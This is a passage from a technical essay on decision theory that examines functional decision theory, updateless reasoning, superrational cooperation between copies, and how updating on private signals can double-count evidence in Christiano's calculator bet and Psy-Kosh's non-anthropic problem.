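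The paper's blackmail example is a better test, because updating would reverse the answer. A blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent pays $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay, and she has a 0.09% chance of wrongly predicting this of an agent who would refuse. An agent who updated on receiving the blackmail letter would compare losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pay. The FDT agent calculates that a payer always receives the letter and loses $1,000, while a refuser receives it 0.09% of the time and loses $900 on average. It therefore refuses, even after receiving the letter. If the blackmailer's error rate were above 0.1%, refusing would cost more than $1,000 on average and the agent would pay. This calculation requires that the agent has not updated on x, though P may still include whatever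 the agent learned before the problem began.

FDT needs the graph G to determine what would change if the function returned a different output. A deterministic function returns only one output on a given input, so supposing a different one means supposing something logically impossible, which philosophers call a *counterpossible*. Garrabrant's construction does not require such a supposition, because it treats the action as an ordinary uncertain variable.

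Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe what makes such a graph hard to build. The agent would have to recognize its own algorithm rewritten in another programming language. It would also have to handle algorithms that correlate with its own without referring to it, and an opponent that copies its action 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise.

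Soares and Fallenstein also consider an agent that doesn't use the graph. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and looks for a proof that one of its actions implies the outcome. In the copies' game, it finds no proof that either action gets it 3, then finds a proof that cooperating gets it 2, so it cooperates. The same search can go wrong when it evaluates another program, because a false statement implies everything. If a program always returns "Low", one can prove that it doesn't return "Medium", and therefore that its returning "Medium" implies the best outcome, even if only "High" would bring that outcome. They explain that this error doesn't arise when the agent evaluates itself, but they still doubt that logical implication is the right account of counterpossibles.

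MacDermott and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody yet knew how to determine the results of a logical intervention from observation and experiment.

### When one action at a time is enough

An intervention on the output at x doesn't change the outputs on other inputs unless the graph connects them. The agent can safely choose each output separately in this way if the effect of its choice for one observation doesn't depend on what it would do on the others. A function with this property is *affine*, meaning it is a constant plus a separate term for each choice, with no products of choices.

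The numbered prisoner's dilemma from the previous section has an affine payoff. Let p and q be the probabilities that the program cooperates on reading 1 and on reading 2. Before either copy reads its number, its expected payoff is

1 + p/2 + q/2.

Cooperating on 1 adds 1/2 whatever q is, and cooperating on 2 adds 1/2 whatever p is. Each copy can therefore use the prior to choose only its own output, and both will cooperate. They don't need to assume that S(2) follows S(1) or compare whole mappings.

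The game in which the copies win $10 for choosing different letters isn't affine. If p and q are now the probabilities of choosing A, each copy expects 10(p + q − 2pq) dollars. Choosing A instead of B on 1 gains $10 if the other copy chooses B and loses $10 if it chooses A, so the value of each output depends on the other.

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* argues that choosing single outputs also fails in a prisoner's dilemma with roles. A random draw makes one copy the guard and the other the inmate:

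| | Guard's payoff | Inmate's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 4 | 3 |
| **Only the guard defects** | 6 | −5 |
| **Only the inmate defects** | −4 | 5 |
| **Both defect** | 0 | −1 |

According to *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, an FDT agent who is the guard intervenes on its output for "guard", treats the output for "inmate" as fixed, and defects. The inmate does the same, so they end up with 0 and −1 instead of 4 and 3. The post explicitly assumes that FDT is updateless, but that assumption undermines the argument. An agent that hasn't updated on its role counts both payoffs as equally likely to be its own. If g and i are the probabilities of cooperating as guard and as inmate, its expected payoff is

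−0.5 + g + i + 2gi.

Cooperating as guard adds 1 + 2i, which is positive for every i, and cooperating as inmate adds 1 + 2g. An updateless agent therefore cooperates even if it chooses one output at a time and assumes no link between the two. The guard defects only if it counts the guard's payoff alone, which amounts to updating on its role. The payoff across both roles isn't affine, because it contains the product gi, so affineness is sufficient but not necessary for choosing one action at a time to work.

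The post is right that choosing single outputs can go wrong, as the $10 game shows. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies, and that choosing policies makes a difference in some problems with several agents.

### Approximating the effect of one action

*UDT1.01*, a 2024 series of posts by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, applies the idea to longer sequences of observations. An environment is *locally affine* if, after every history of observations, the probability of each next observation is an affine function of the agent's policy. In such an environment, one can calculate how much an action after one history influences what follows another without specifying the rest of the policy. A table of these influences needs roughly one entry for each pair of histories, while a general environment may require a separate entry for every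 policy.

This condition concerns probabilities, and the expected payoff can fail to be affine even when it holds. In Diffractor's "Surprise Game", the agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared, and the monster is prepared with the same probability p that the agent fights. That probability is affine in p. But the agent wins only if it fights and the monster is unprepared, which has probability p(1 − p), so the expected payoff is

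(1 − p)/2 + p(1 − p) = 1/2 + p/2 − p².

The best value of p is 1/4, which gives a payoff of 9/16. An agent that always takes the safe reward gets 1/2, and one that always fights gets 0.

Diffractor addresses this by starting from a guess at the agent's own policy and calculating how a small change in one action would affect the expected payoff. Near the guess, the payoff is approximately affine, so this effect is well defined. In the Surprise Game, an agent gains by fighting slightly more often if it expects to fight with probability below 1/4, and slightly less often if it expects a probability above 1/4.

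*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, a later post in the series, divides the effect of an action into several parts. An action can causally affect the agent's future. It can also affect what the agent has already observed, because something predicted the action, and branches in which the agent observed something else. Another term corrects for the later agent's failure to consider the special power of early commitments.

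The approximation may reach only a local optimum, such as "A for both" in the version of the numbered-copies game where two Bs pay more. The agent also needs a reasonably accurate guess of what it would do after observations it hasn't made. In the game that pays for different letters, if the agent guesses that it is equally likely to choose either letter, the two choices still tie.

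## Whether the link survives when the two computations have different information

So far, the case for leaving an observation out of the comparison has rested on games in which updating earns less. A simpler argument starts from what a logical link is:

1. A logical link holds between two outputs because the same reasoning produces both.
2. Reasoning that relies on a fact the linked computation lacks is not reasoning that the linked computation carries out.
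3. Therefore, a choice made by such reasoning supports no conclusion about what the linked computation chooses.

Suppose a copy draws a red ball from an urn and its twin draws a blue one. If the copy's reasoning for cooperating includes the step "my ball is red", the twin's reasoning contains no such step, so the copy can't infer from its own choice that the twin cooperates too. If the copy's reasoning never mentions the ball, the twin goes through the same steps and reaches the same conclusion. According to this argument, a copy that wants to infer its twin's choice from its own must reason only from what they both know.

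### What Hofstadter assumed the players share

The argument developed from *superrationality*, an idea that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter presented in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He had asked twenty friends to choose C or D, without consulting anyone, as their move in a prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen. Two players would get $3 each if both chose C and $1 each if both chose D. If they chose differently, the one who chose D would get $5 and the other nothing. Each friend would therefore get $57 if all chose C, and $19 if all chose D.

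Hofstadter thought the right answer was C. If reasoning settles the matter, every rational player will reach the same answer, so the only possible results are twenty Cs or twenty Ds, and each player prefers twenty Cs. He compared the players to two schoolchildren in distant counties who both divide 507 by 13. If the girl gets 39, she can expect the boy to get 39 too, provided he divides correctly. If she first writes 49 and then corrects it, the correction changes what she expects him to have written without affecting what he wrote.

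The comparison works because both children have the same problem. If the boy had to divide 520 by 13, the girl's 39 wouldn't be his answer, even though they both use long division. She could still predict his answer, but only by working out what long division gives for his numbers.

Hofstadter wanted the players to share more than intelligence, so he tried to give them all "the same image of the situation", in which everyone used reasoning alone. Superrational players also rely on each other to be rational, rely on each other to rely on this, and so on. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, applies superrationality to agents in distant parts of the universe and explicitly states that players can work out each other's decisions if everyone knows that everyone is rational "and has the same information".

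Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and got $43 each, while six cooperated and got $15 each. Sending people the same letter was evidently not enough to make them reason alike. Hofstadter later wished he had stressed in the letter that all the players were rational. He also thought some of the cooperators did so for the wrong reasons. One simply didn't want a magazine to print that he had defected.

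Another player, Scott Buresh, came close to Hofstadter's reasoning. He assumed everybody went through the same mental process as he did. He felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he expected about a third of the players to cooperate. He then calculated that he would earn about three times as much against such a group by defecting, and defected. Hofstadter objected that other calculating players would make the same calculation. Buresh had used his own inclinations as evidence about the others, but had treated his calculation as his alone.

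### Three private signals in the copies' game

In the copies' game, each copy starts with 1. A copy that cooperates gives up 1, and its twin receives 2. Two cooperators each get 1 − 1 + 2 = 2, and a lone defector gets 1 + 2 = 3.

One copy of a program is in a red room and the other is in a green room, but the color doesn't affect the payoffs. Because their inputs differ, running the same program no longer guarantees that they make the same choice. But each copy can compare mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 2, with mutual defection, which gives each of them 1, without using the color. If both copies decide this way, they both cooperate.

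Oesterheld gives similar examples. One near-copy may have forgotten a childhood memory, another may be better at basketball, and their letters may come in different fonts. He argues that the correlation between their choices stays strong as long as such differences don't affect anyone's reasoning.

In *Notes on Can you control the past*, a series of comments on Carlsmith's essay, Nate Soares argues that cooperation requires only the decision algorithm to occur in both minds, and that this algorithm is much smaller than a whole mind. He imagines himself and Carlsmith in a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best if they hunt the stag together. Each would recognize the game, make the same short calculation and hunt the stag. If they instead had to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, with a bonus for drawing the same one, they would probably fail to match, because each man's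 drawing would depend on details of his personality. Soares adds that a person can let such details "bleed into" a decision, or keep them out by reducing the problem to an abstract one.

The shared-reasoning argument doesn't explain why a copy should keep private facts, such as the color of its room, out of its decision. A copy in the red room might reason, "My twin isn't in a red room, so it isn't reasoning as I am now. My choice therefore tells me nothing about its choice, and I can safely defect." By the argument's own standard, this inference is valid. But its twin can reason in the same way about the green room, and then both defect and get 1. Both copies follow the same rule, that having any private fact makes it safe to defect, even though their private facts differ.

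**A private coin.** Now let each copy toss its own fair coin and see only that result. The coins don't affect the payoffs. A copy considers defecting on heads and cooperating on tails. If its twin follows the same policy, there are four equally likely cases:

| Own coin | Twin's coin | Own choice | Twin's choice | Own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Defect | Defect | 1 |
| Heads | Tails | Defect | Cooperate | 3 |
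| Tails | Heads | Cooperate | Defect | 0 |
| Tails | Tails | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 |

The average is 1.5, while always cooperating gives 2. More generally, if both copies use independent private signals to cooperate with probability p, each expects 1 + p, which is highest when p = 1. Hofstadter also considered players who roll dice to decide. With his payoffs, each of two players expects 1 + 3p − p², which is also highest when p = 1.

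The table also shows that the copies that see tails bear the loss. A copy that has seen heads expects (1 + 3)/2 = 2 from "defect on heads", the same as if both always cooperated, while a copy that has seen tails expects (0 + 2)/2 = 1. If the payoff for defecting alone were 3.2, the copy that saw heads would expect 2.1 and prefer to defect, although the policy would still average only 1.55 before the toss. As in the numbered prisoner's dilemma, updating would make the copy prefer a policy that is worse ex ante.

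**A signal that cooperation would fail.** Suppose instead that each copy's cooperation has an independent 1/2 chance of failing to reach the twin. Cooperating then still costs 1 but gives the twin nothing. A lamp in each room lights up if that copy's cooperation would fail, and only that copy can see it. The common policies now have these values:

| Policy | Start | Cost of own cooperation | Received from twin | Expected payoff |
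|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Always defect** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Cooperate only if the lamp is off** | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Cooperate only if the lamp is on** | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The best policy uses the private signal. A copy whose lamp is on saves 1 by defecting and takes nothing from its twin. It can't conclude that its twin also defects, since the twin's lamp may be off, but it needs the lamp only to learn what its own cooperation would do. Even a lamp that is right only 80% of the time raises the value of the third policy to 1 − 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, which is more than the copies could get by ignoring the lamp.

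A signal that is unrelated to the payoffs can also be useful if the players need to act differently. In Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, twenty people may each send a telegram, and a sender wins a billion dollars only if nobody else sends one. If all make the same definite choice, either twenty telegrams arrive or none do, and nobody wins. If each rolls a twenty-sided die and sends a telegram only if it lands on one particular face, there is about a 38% chance that exactly one telegram arrives, so each player has a little under a 2% chance of winning.

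Hofstadter asks why someone with a bad roll shouldn't send a telegram anyway, since they have nothing to lose. He replies that a person who would do so never really decided to follow the die. The reason is that sending on both good and bad rolls is the same policy as always sending, and if all twenty follow it, nobody wins.

### What breaks a link

A difference in information doesn't by itself break the link. The copies in the red and green rooms both cooperate if neither relies on the color. If their program responds to a private signal, the copies may act differently, but they still have the same policy. For example, if each copy flips its own coin and defects only on heads, they choose the same act only half the time, but each would do what the other does if it saw the other's coin. This link between policies breaks if the twin runs a program that responds differently to the same inputs.

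The claim that a twin doesn't carry out reasoning that relies on facts it lacks is therefore ambiguous. A twin that sees tails doesn't carry out the particular steps that begin with "my coin landed heads", but it can still apply the rule behind them by working out what the program would do on heads. So a copy can't simply assume that a twin with a different input will produce the same output, though the argument leaves open whether it can draw other conclusions about the twin.

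It also doesn't show that the copy mustn't update. In the urn game, a copy that draws red can infer that its twin's ball is probably red too. This inference relies on the two draws coming from the same urn, and would be just as sound if the twin ran an unrelated program. Excluding it requires a further reason. In the coin game, the reason was that "defect on heads" is worse ex ante, and both copies could agree on this before the toss because their prospects were identical. Agents with different goals may not share such a standard.

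### Copies that are not exact

Outside thought experiments, two agents will rarely run the same code. Kollin argues in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* that this matters a great deal for theories that intervene on the output of an algorithm. Agents with limited time and computing power can only approximate an ideal updateless theory, for instance by sampling possible outcomes or using rules of thumb. Two agents will probably approximate it differently and so run different algorithms. In a causal graph, the ideal theory influences both approximations, but neither approximation influences the other.

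Some illustrative numbers show what follows. Suppose that each agent returns the ideal theory's recommendation with probability 0.9, and that their errors are independent. Neither agent knows whether the ideal theory recommends cooperating, so both give this a probability of 1/2. The two agents then make the same choice with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The value of each option depends on how an agent supposes its own choice:

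| How the agent supposes its choice | Twin cooperates if it cooperates | Twin cooperates if it defects | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intervening on its own algorithm** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| **Conditioning on its own output** | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.64 | 1.36 |

The agent that intervenes treats its twin's choice as fixed because its twin runs a different algorithm, so it defects, as a CDT agent would. The agent that conditions treats its own cooperation as evidence that the ideal theory recommends cooperating, and so that its twin will probably cooperate too. With these payoffs, conditioning favors cooperation as long as each approximation is right more than about 85% of the time.

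Kollin concludes that logical causation is brittle and evidential reasoning is not. He adds that the evidential link holds only if nothing screens it off. For example, if an agent already knows that the ideal theory recommends cooperating, the twin will cooperate with probability 0.9 whatever the agent does, and conditioning favors defecting by 1. Conditioning is therefore robust to small differences in code but can be very sensitive to what the agent knows.

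Kollin considers several ways to rescue the version that intervenes. One is that the two agents might happen to use the same approximation. In the copies' game, an agent would need to think this more than 50% likely before cooperating was worthwhile, since cooperating takes 1 from its payoff and adds 2 only if the algorithms are the same. Kollin thinks the probability is far too low because there are so many ways to approximate a theory. The agents might instead try to choose an obvious approximation that both would think of, but an agent with more computing power would have to give up some accuracy to match the other.

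A more promising way to preserve the link is to say that both agents might follow the ideal theory exactly in problems as simple as a prisoner's dilemma, and approximate it only in harder ones. Kollin answers that they would have to divide problems into simple and hard ones in exactly the same way, because he treats a decision theory as a huge table of situations and actions, and a single difference makes it a different table. This requirement seems too strict, since Yudkowsky and Soares's rule intervenes on the output for one input, and two programs can share the subroutine that handles that input while differing elsewhere. Gary Drescher was similarly loose in describing FDT's predecessor, timeless decision theory, which he said counts the consequences wherever the computation is "approximately physically instantiated".

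A commenter on Kollin's post questions the rules for drawing the graph and argues that people add logical nodes to a causal model to get a practical model of what happens when they decide. On this view, the history of an agent's software doesn't determine which nodes it must use, and agents who care about different things can use different ones. Two agents with slightly different code could then represent both of their choices as outputs of one node, and under FDT they should cooperate.

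The reply removes the brittleness, but it makes FDT's advice depend on how the agent draws its graph. If any strong correlation justified a shared node, the smoker in the lesion problem could put the lesion and her choice under one node, and FDT would advise her not to smoke. There must be a limit on which nodes an agent may merge. Kollin finds the same gap in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Levinstein and Soares have an FDT agent cooperate with a twin that runs "a close approximation" of its algorithm, but he finds no explanation of why a close approximation is enough.

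Kollin claims only that, other things being equal, people who want their updateless theory to cooperate reliably with similar opponents should prefer the evidential version. He accepts that this version can also fail if two agents begin with different principles and develop separately, or if they have too little computing power to notice that their choices are correlated.

### Which computations count as the same

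Even with exact copies, it may be unclear what making "the same choice" means. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* compares two games in which you and an exact copy each choose heads or tails. In the matching game, you each get 1 if your choices are the same. You reason that your copy will do whatever you do, so you choose heads and win. In the mismatching game, you each get 1 only if your choices differ. By the same reasoning, any definite choice loses. The best you can do is choose at random, which wins half the time, or never if your copy gets the same random numbers.

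Yet swapping the names of one player's options turns either game into the other. Standard game theory ignores the names of options, so it treats the two games as equivalent, but superrational reasoning gives different results for them. A commenter on the post points out that players who can see a player number could use it to choose differently, as the copies in Dai's $10 game do. The post's author replies that twins who can see their numbers don't have to play alike in the prisoner's dilemma either.

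The copies don't have to ignore their private numbers in the numbered prisoner's dilemma or use them in the $10 game, but they get the best payoffs if they do. Their different numbers therefore lead to different choices only in the $10 game, where the best common policy uses the numbers.

The names of the options also matter less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the matching game. If someone swapped the labels on one copy's buttons, each copy could still look for the button that takes 1 from it and gives its twin 2. In the matching game, heads and tails differ only in their labels.

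The philosopher Will MacAskill raises a more general problem in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means "negative" in the foreign country, the second calculator works out the answer and then reverses its sign. If the sign means "positive" there, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks no further fact settles which algorithm the second calculator is running. If he is right, whether a predictor has run your algorithm depends on how you choose to interpret her symbols, and FDT could recommend one box or two depending on that choice.

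A theory of when a physical process carries out a computation might not settle the matter, because MacAskill notes that most such theories allow one process to carry out many computations at once. If some process in the US economy happened to correspond to your algorithm, supposing that the algorithm gave a different output would also mean supposing a different economy, even though that difference is irrelevant to your choice.

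The calculator example is less damaging to logical links themselves. Someone who sees 56,088 on the ordinary calculator can predict that the foreign one will show −56,088 for the same calculation, whatever the minus sign means. FDT also needs a theory of counterpossibles, and Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that FDT's proponents admit they lack a satisfactory one.

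MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice can change abruptly. He describes a physical process that both inclines people to take one box and causes the opaque box to be full. Under FDT, this is a mere correlation, so the theory recommends taking both boxes. If the process is gradually made more like a predictor, he argues, FDT must at some point switch to recommending one box, even though only a tiny physical detail has changed.

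The same fault appears in Kollin's twins case, where a trivial change to one copy's code is enough to make an FDT agent defect instead of cooperate. An agent that uses conditional probabilities also switches at a threshold, but the two options are equally good there, so a small error about the strength of the link does little harm.

Another of MacAskill's examples shows that what an agent already knows can still change the answer. In it, a predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. FDT would recommend taking both boxes, because this predictor has no model of anyone's reasoning. Under EDT, a woman who doesn't know her own nationality has some reason to take one box, since that would be evidence that she is Scottish and that the opaque box is full. If she already knows she is Scottish, she knows everything the predictor relied on, so her choice gives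 her no further evidence about the prediction, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

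## How updating on a private signal can count the same evidence twice

In the numbered prisoner's dilemma, updating did harm because each copy cared only about its own payoff and could tell from its number which payoff that was. Updating can also lose money when all the copies want exactly the same thing, as in an example with a calculator from the computer scientist Paul Christiano. In *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, DiGiovanni (2024) treats this example as one of the main objections to combining EDT with "anthropic" updating, meaning updating on facts about one's own place among observers, such as "I see this display".

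### The calculator bet

Let X be a mathematical statement that you haven't checked, for instance that some square number leaves a remainder of 139,926 when divided by 314,159. You give X a probability of 50%. You then check it on a calculator that gives the wrong answer at random 1% of the time, and the calculator displays "X is true". Somebody now offers you a bet that pays $1 if X is true and costs you $1,000 if X is false.

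For a single bettor who is 99% confident, risking $1,000 to win $1 is a bad bet, with an expected value of 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01. The bettor would break even by risking $99 to win $1.

Now suppose that the universe is very large and contains N copies of you. Each has its own calculator, each gets this offer if its display says "true", and each cares only about the total that all the copies win. An EDT agent that updates first raises its probability for X to 99%. It then asks what follows if it takes the bet. The copies that also saw "true" are in the same situation, so they take it too. If X is true, there are 0.99N of them, and they win $0.99N between them. If X is false, there are only 0.01N, and they lose $1,000 each, or $10N. The bet therefore appears to be worth

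0.99 × $0.99N − 0.01 × $10N ≈ +$0.88N,

and the agent accepts it. Before anyone looks at a display, the policy of betting on "true" leads to the same two totals, but each has a probability of one half:

0.5 × $0.99N − 0.5 × $10N ≈ −$4.5N.

With a thousand copies, each bettor expects the group to gain about $880, but the policy they follow loses about $4,500 on average.

The missing loss is in the cases that an agent stops considering once it has seen "true". From the ex ante point of view, your own display is equally likely to say either thing:

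| Your own display | Probability of X | Value to the group if every copy that sees "true" bets |
|---|---|---|
| **"True"** | 99% | +$0.88N |
| **"False"** | 1% | −$9.89N |

The two rows average to the −$4.5N above. In the second row you don't bet, but the copies that saw "true" still do, because they run your program. The payoffs are therefore not local, and updating can be harmful.

### Which odds the agent accepts

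To derive the size of the error, let p be the prior probability of X, r the calculator's reliability, and s the amount risked to win $1. Let L = r/(1 − r), the factor by which a display of "true" multiplies the odds on X.

Ex ante, betting on "true" is worth N × [p r − (1 − p)(1 − r) s]. This is positive when

s < p/(1 − p) × L.

The updating agent starts from the odds on the right of that inequality, because they are the updated odds on X. It then multiplies the gain by rN bettors and the loss by (1 − r)N bettors. The ratio of those numbers is L again, so it accepts whenever

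s < p/(1 − p) × L².

When the prior is even, p/(1 − p) is 1, and the odds that the agent accepts are the square of the correct ones:

| Reliability | Most it should risk to win $1 | Most it will risk |
|---|---|---|
| **60%** | $1.50 | $2.25 |
| **90%** | $9 | $81 |
| **99%** | $99 | $9,801 |

Christiano's stake of $1,000 falls between $99 and $9,801, so the two calculations give different answers about whether to risk it. With an uneven prior, the updating agent counts the evidence twice but the prior only once. If you had started at 1% for X, a display of "true" would bring you to even odds, and you should risk at most $1, but the updating agent would risk up to $99.

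### The four assumptions

Christiano lists the assumptions that produce this result:

1. You have impartial values. You care about the total, whoever receives it.
2. The universe contains many copies of you that face the same decision. He finds this plausible, chiefly because of interpretations of quantum mechanics in which every possible result of a measurement occurs.
3. You treat logical uncertainty in the same way as uncertainty about empirical facts.
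4. You first form your beliefs by updating, and then apply EDT to them.

Without the first assumption, the agent counts only its own winnings, so the number of other bettors doesn't affect its decision and it correctly stops at $99. But selfish copies face a different problem, which Christiano illustrates with a button. If copy A presses it, A loses $1 and copy B gains $2. If B presses it, nothing happens. Copies that don't know which they are will press. If A first sees a letter "A" telling it which copy it is, whether it presses depends on whether it still cares about B. Christiano considers this a question of values or identity rather than of how to calculate.

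The second assumption introduces the multiplication by the number of bettors, so a lone agent bets correctly. The double counting also depends on the calculators erring independently. A commenter on Christiano's argument observes that whether 99% of the copies see the right answer depends on what kind of large universe this is and where the randomness comes from. If a single fault struck every calculator at once, all N copies would see the same display, making it a shared observation instead of a private one. The gain and the loss would then both be multiplied by N, and the agent would stop at $99.

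The third assumption is less important. X only needs to have the same truth value for every copy, so it could also be a claim about a physical constant measured with an unreliable instrument. If X described a coin that each copy tossed separately, about half the copies would see "true" regardless of how your coin landed. The number of bettors would then carry no information about your coin, and the extra factor of L would disappear.

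That leaves the fourth assumption, and this is the one Christiano gives up.

### Updating as a description of the calculation

On his account, the agent uses the calculator's verdict twice, first when it forms its belief about X and again when it asks how many copies would have seen this display and would therefore choose as it does. An agent that cares about all the copies, and treats their choices as linked to its own, can't avoid the second use, because it has to add up what they all receive. To avoid counting the verdict twice, it has to leave the verdict out when it forms its belief about X.

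Christiano argues that an agent can learn from evidence without updating its prior. He thinks the usual arguments for updating are about betting. They show at what odds one should bet after an observation, not that the updated probabilities should go into the expected-utility calculation. An agent that leaves the prior at 50% and counts the bettors gives the winning case a weight of 0.5 × 0.99N and the losing case 0.5 × 0.01N. The ratio is 99 to 1, so the agent bets as if it had updated to 99%. A lone agent has no other bettors to count, so it has to get the 0.99 and 0.01 from updating. In his view, updating and causation both describe what happens inside a correct calculation and aren't inputs to it. Other principles, such as a preference for simple hypotheses, can still guide the choice of prior.

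### Whether the second count is a mistake

In *Lukas Finnveden's Shortform*, a 2026 discussion thread, Finnveden calls such bets "dumb and surely-avoidable accounting errors" and argues that proofs can lead to a similar error. Several people in the thread disagree. Jesse Clifton doesn't find the updating agent's behavior in the calculator bet obviously problematic, or clearly worse than maximizing by the prior. He objects to a different case, in which an agent plans to copy itself if it wins a lottery.

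Another reply in that thread is that seeing "true" does tell the agent two things, that X is probably true and that many linked copies are probably betting with it. The reply's analogy is a single person who looks at a 99% reliable calculator and sees "true". A device then makes N copies of her with probability 0.99 if the display was right and 0.01 if it was wrong. She and her copies now get the bet, and for large N it does seem right to accept odds of almost 10,000 to 1.

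It is right in that case, and the ex ante calculation gives the same answer. The chance that X is true, the display correct and the copies made is 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.99. The chance that X is false, the display wrong and the copies made is 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01. The ratio is 9,801 to 1. But this case involves two chance events, the display and the copying. In Christiano's bet, the copies exist from the start, and the number that see "true" depends only on X. The other copies bet whenever they see "true" themselves, even when your own display says "false". The analogy would fit if they could bet only when *you* had seen "true".

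A commenter on Christiano's original argument defends the second count differently, by considering the copies that saw "false". Suppose they get a matching offer to bet against X, and their choices are also linked to yours. You are then deciding whether all N copies bet on whatever their displays show. If X is true, 0.99N copies win $1 each and 0.01N lose $1,000 each, for a total of about −$9N. The total is the same if X is false, so you refuse however confident you are in X. At other stakes, you would accept odds of up to 99 to 1, which is correct even though you updated. The commenter concludes that the agent in Christiano's version can reasonably accept worse odds, because no linked copy bets on the wrong side when X is true.

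This fix works only if both groups are offered the bet. If only the copies that saw "true" may bet, those that saw "false" have nothing to choose, and the calculation again gives +$0.88N. Another commenter considers identical reinforcement learners (programs that adjust their behavior to the rewards they receive) that are rewarded for the group's total. If each round offers the bet to only one group, picked at random, the commenter expects them to learn to take the losing bet, because fewer of them learn from each loss than from each win.

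One participant in Finnveden's thread would link the agent even more widely, to everyone in the universe who has to bet on a question they know nothing about. Most of those bettors are in unrelated games, and the agent would like all of them to bet in the way that is best ex ante. Its own choice is evidence of theirs, so it bets that way itself. Finnveden grants that this might be right but finds it unsatisfying, because an agent that thought some decision was important and widespread enough to outweigh all the unrelated ones would make an exception for it and count the evidence twice. The participant answers that such a situation would have to be extreme. Even so, the argument makes sensible betting depend on what distant strangers are doing, although they have no stake in the bet. Links between agents with different observations can also cause losses. Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping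 Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) uses such links to build a set of bets that is sure to lose.

### Theories other than EDT

Christiano aims his argument at EDT, but it applies equally to a theory that updates and then traces the logical effects of its choice on all its copies, a case raised by a commenter. Such an agent supposes that its function returns "bet" on seeing "true", which means that every copy that saw "true" bets. The totals are again $0.99N and −$10N, so the agent accepts when it assigns X a probability of 99%. Finnveden also doubts that FDT obviously does better here. FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares define it would refuse the bet, but only because it doesn't update.

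CDT has no such trouble. A CDT agent treats the other copies' bets as fixed, so its own choice adds only its own expected winnings of −$9.01, and it refuses. The error therefore comes from a combination, as one can see by listing the highest odds that each kind of agent accepts:

| | Counts only its own bet | Counts every copy that saw "true" |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps X at 50%** | 1 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
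| **Updates X to 99%** | 99 to 1 | 9,801 to 1 |

In the top left cell, the agent makes the opposite mistake of ignoring the evidence. DiGiovanni shows that weak links can cause this mistake too. In his example, ten people enter a room and a coin is flipped. On heads, one person picked at random gets a red jacket, and on tails all ten do. Everyone in a red jacket may accept a deal that pays $(1 + C) on heads and costs $1 on tails. One person collects on heads and ten people pay on tails, so the deal is good for the group only if C is more than 9.

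If you find that you have a red jacket, keep the probability of heads at 50%, and assume that everyone in red will choose as you do, you get the right answer. But they might not all choose alike. If you expect only half of the other nine to choose as you do, you count 5.5 people paying on tails instead of ten, and you accept whenever C is more than 4.5. So an agent that gives up updating to avoid counting the evidence twice can end up counting it less than once. It can avoid this by evaluating its policy from before anyone had a jacket, because that takes into account that each person has only a 1 in 10 chance of getting one on heads. Keeping the probability at 50% after seeing the jacket leaves this out.

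### Ten people and a coin

A participant in Finnveden's thread distrusts intuitions about the calculator bet because nobody has experience of vast numbers of copies. An older problem, which began as a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, produces the same reversal with ordinary people. Yudkowsky had described a person copied into twenty rooms. An unknown binary digit of pi decides whether eighteen rooms are green and two red, or the reverse. The copies in green rooms may vote to give $1 to everyone in a green room and take $3 from everyone in a red one. Before waking, the copies value a unanimous "yes" at −$20. A copy that wakes in a green room, updates to a 90% probability that most rooms are green, and cares about all twenty copies values it at +$5.60.

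The pseudonymous commenter Psy-Kosh, in *Actually... how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*, pointed out that the copying was unnecessary. Twenty people could meet, agree on a plan and each draw a marble from a bucket with eighteen marbles of one color and two of the other. Those who drew green would then vote under the same rules. *Solve Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem* restates the problem with ten people who want to raise money for a charity. They go to separate rooms, and a fair coin decides how many of them will be "deciders". Each decider learns that he or she is one, but not how many others there are, and must say "yea" or "nay". The charity then receives:

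| Coin | Deciders | All say "yea" | All say "nay" | They disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1 | $100 | $700 | – |
| **Tails** | 9 | $1,000 | $700 | $0 |

If the ten discuss this beforehand, they will agree on "nay", because "yea" would raise 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $100 = $550 on average, while "nay" would raise $700 for certain.

You are then told that you are a decider. The chance of this was 9/10 on tails and 1/10 on heads, so by Bayes' rule the probability of tails rises to 90%. If all the deciders will answer as you do, "yea" is now worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910. That is more than $700, so you want to abandon the plan. Every other decider reasons the same way, so the group averages $550 instead of $700. Nobody has learned anything surprising, since everyone knew in advance that there would be at least one decider and that each decider would reach this conclusion.

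The 90% is correct, because however the coin lands, nine of the ten people will guess it correctly from their own status. But as a commenter points out, when the coin lands heads, which happens half the time, the one person who guesses wrong is the only one who decides.

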